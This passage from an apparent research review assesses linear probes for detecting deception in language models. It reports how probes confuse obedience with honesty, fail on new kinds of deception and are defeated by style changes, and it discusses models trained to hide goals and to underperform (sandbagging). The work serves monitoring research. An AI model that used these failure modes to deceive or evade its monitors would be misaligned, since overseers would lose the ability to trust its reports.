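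In the table, a high AUROC means the probe rates true answers as more honest than false ones, and a score near 0 means it almost always does the reverse. The second row shows an adapted version of the first probe.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
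| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructed-Pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Similar pairs, different fitting method | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Roleplaying | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
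| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes did well when the prompt revealed the label, but several fell below chance when it didn't. They did worse on the compliance test, where all but one tended to rate the wrong answer that followed instructions as the honest one. The exception ranked answers backwards on two other tests. Developers train chat models both to be honest and to follow instructions, so the two usually go together, and the probes apparently learned obedience as part of honesty.

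The character tests are harder to interpret because they label acting as lying. A probe that detects real intentions should give an acted reply a low score, so the 0.44 may make Instructed-Pairs look weaker than it is. The failure on Compliance is clearer because neither answer involves playing a character.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false statements, their negations, and questions that followed an instruction to answer wrongly. They supplied both a correct and a wrong answer to each question and labelled the answers by truth, so obedience no longer predicted honesty. The researchers acknowledge that the probe's perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because the training data includes much the same conflict. Its results on the characters are better evidence, and it also scored at least 0.90 on these with two Gemma models. But the labels record only truth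 and falsehood, so the probe was not trained to flag true statements that mislead.

There are probably other misleading cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the likelihood, persona belief and compliance tests almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.17 on the characters with the same prompt.

### Reading a lie and telling one

Labelled web text adds another difficulty, because the model reads the deceptive text but doesn't write it. Suppose a developer trains a probe on thousands of emails like the parcel scam, with genuine customs notices as the honest examples. The model's activations might encode that the sender is probably lying, that the email asks for money, or that the English is clumsy. The probe could use any of these, and none of them requires the model to intend to deceive. The probe might then flag a chat in which the model warns a user about the scam, and miss one in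 which the model conceals its own mistake.

Probing a model while it reads deceptive text can still provide a strong signal for some purposes. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by models that use software tools, probed GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as it read transcripts written by a Gemini model. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% at a threshold that flagged 1%. GLM hadn't deceived anyone, so the probe must have detected something about the text GLM was reading. That could be useful for monitoring Gemini, but it doesn't show whether the probe would respond to GLM's own lies.

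*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compares probes trained on four kinds of data. Three are the model's own replies, given to ordinary prompts, to prompts that give it an incentive to behave in a certain way, or to direct instructions. The fourth is off-policy text. Probes for behaviour evident from the words themselves generalised well to new subjects, but probes for deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance, which depend on intention, were much less robust.

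This suggests that web labels are more useful for harm than for deception. A threat is threatening whether the model reads it or writes it, so a harm probe may transfer between the two cases. For deception, the study proposes testing a probe on replies in which the model had an incentive to deceive and using the result to predict whether the probe will fail in real monitoring.

Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to testing deception as an act. They used models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, and compared these false denials with the models' honest denials of goals they didn't have. After each denial they asked, "Did you respond truthfully?", and probed the activations. Across eight models, the probe's median AUROC was 0.91. A score based on the model's own report did equally well.

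The probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on one model trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, in which case its denials weren't lies. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports this explanation. But this reasoning risks becoming circular, because researchers can't use labels to judge a probe if they accept the labels when the probe succeeds and question them when it fails.

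*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) raises the same concern about specially trained models in general, which may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The paper also reports label errors in a widely used set of lies told under pressure. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that what detects deception in a model doesn't always control it.

### Remedies and how far they have been tested

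Researchers have proposed several ways to make deception probes more reliable. The hardest test for a probe is detecting a kind of deception that is absent from the training data.

| Remedy | Training examples | Test on deception | New kind of deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied styles | Instructed lies in several styles | Instructed lies in other styles | No |
| Conflicting instructions | True and false statements | Characters with false beliefs | Yes, if playing a character counts as lying |
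| Persona coordinates | One of five deception datasets | The other four | Yes |
| Subspace selection | Roleplaying | Insider trading and Sandbagging | Yes |
| Few positives, many negatives | Lies from MASK | Other lies from MASK | No |

Kumar proposed training probes on varied styles after finding that a simple change of style could defeat one. When the prompt asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write like a pirate, a robot or a poet, among other styles, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.485. Kumar blamed narrow training data and retrained the probe with examples in four of the eight styles. The retrained probe's average AUROC on the other four was 0.983.

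However, Kumar also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without varied styles already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the recovery from 0.485 therefore came with the change of layer, and varied styles added only 0.062. They may have helped indirectly, since Kumar chose the new layer while training on them. The ordinary probe for the smaller 4-billion-parameter model also did much better in the second experiment than in the first, and Kumar doesn't explain why.

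Varied styles don't address the larger problem of new kinds of deception. Kumar's probes trained on instructed lies scored between 0.15 and 0.75 on MASK, depending on the model. The lowest score was on the largest model, where the probes ranked honest and deceptive replies mostly in the wrong order.

Persona coordinates and subspace selection both rely on *principal components* to limit which parts of an activation a probe can use. The first component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and each later one is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to those before it.

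In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama models answer the same set of questions while playing 8 deceptive characters, such as a "spin doctor", 7 honest ones, such as a "whistleblower", and a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and calculated the principal components of these averages. Probes that used only the first three components transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets, particularly pairs where transfer had been poor. Transfer got worse between some pairs where it had already been good, and performance fell on some tests that used the same dataset as the training data.

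These tests do cover different kinds of deception, but the models have only 3 and 8 billion parameters, and one test set has 40 texts, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 a sampling error of about 0.08. The coordinates also come from instructions to play deceptive characters, so they may contain some of the same cue as Instructed-Pairs.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) calculated 100 principal components from Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the Roleplaying dataset. For each component, a language model read the texts with the highest and lowest values, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to generalise. The researchers kept the 19 components with the best ratings and trained a new probe on them. The selection required no examples from the test settings.

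| Test | All of the activation | 19 selected components | Selection using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper limit, since a developer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have labels for it. The gain on Insider Trading Report is large, but Sandbagging remains difficult. On Insider Trading Confirmation, the original probe already scored 0.874, and selection made little difference. The components that mattered most to the original probe transferred no better than the full activation, which suggests the probe had learned features specific to Roleplaying.

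Kumar reads similar evidence differently, concluding that deception has no single direction. Probes limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61–0.80 on instructed lies, while those using five components scored at least 0.91. But a linear probe on five components still combines them into one direction, so the result only shows that this direction differs from the one along which activations vary most. The probes' failures to transfer between datasets are better evidence that different kinds of deception need different probes.

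In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) consider a developer who has only a few confirmed lies but many ordinary replies to use as negatives. If deception is rare, labelling all of these replies honest introduces very few errors, and people can check the few positives carefully. The researchers tested this idea on lies from MASK, keeping only questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered correctly without pressure to lie.

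When the training set contained 1 to 10 lies, using 340 honest replies instead of the same number as lies raised the AUROC by an average of 0.055 for the five best probes. With 50 to 150 lies, the gain was only 0.007. The researchers chose the lies at random, so the experiment doesn't test whether carefully chosen ones would work better.

Their only test outside the training distribution used spam rather than deception by the model. They trained probes on emails and tested them on text messages. With 1 to 10 spam emails in the training set, using many negatives raised the AUROC on text messages by just 0.012 and lowered recall at the 1% threshold by 3 percentage points. They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails for training. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real emails, but a ten- or twentyfold increase made the probes worse, probably because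 they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.
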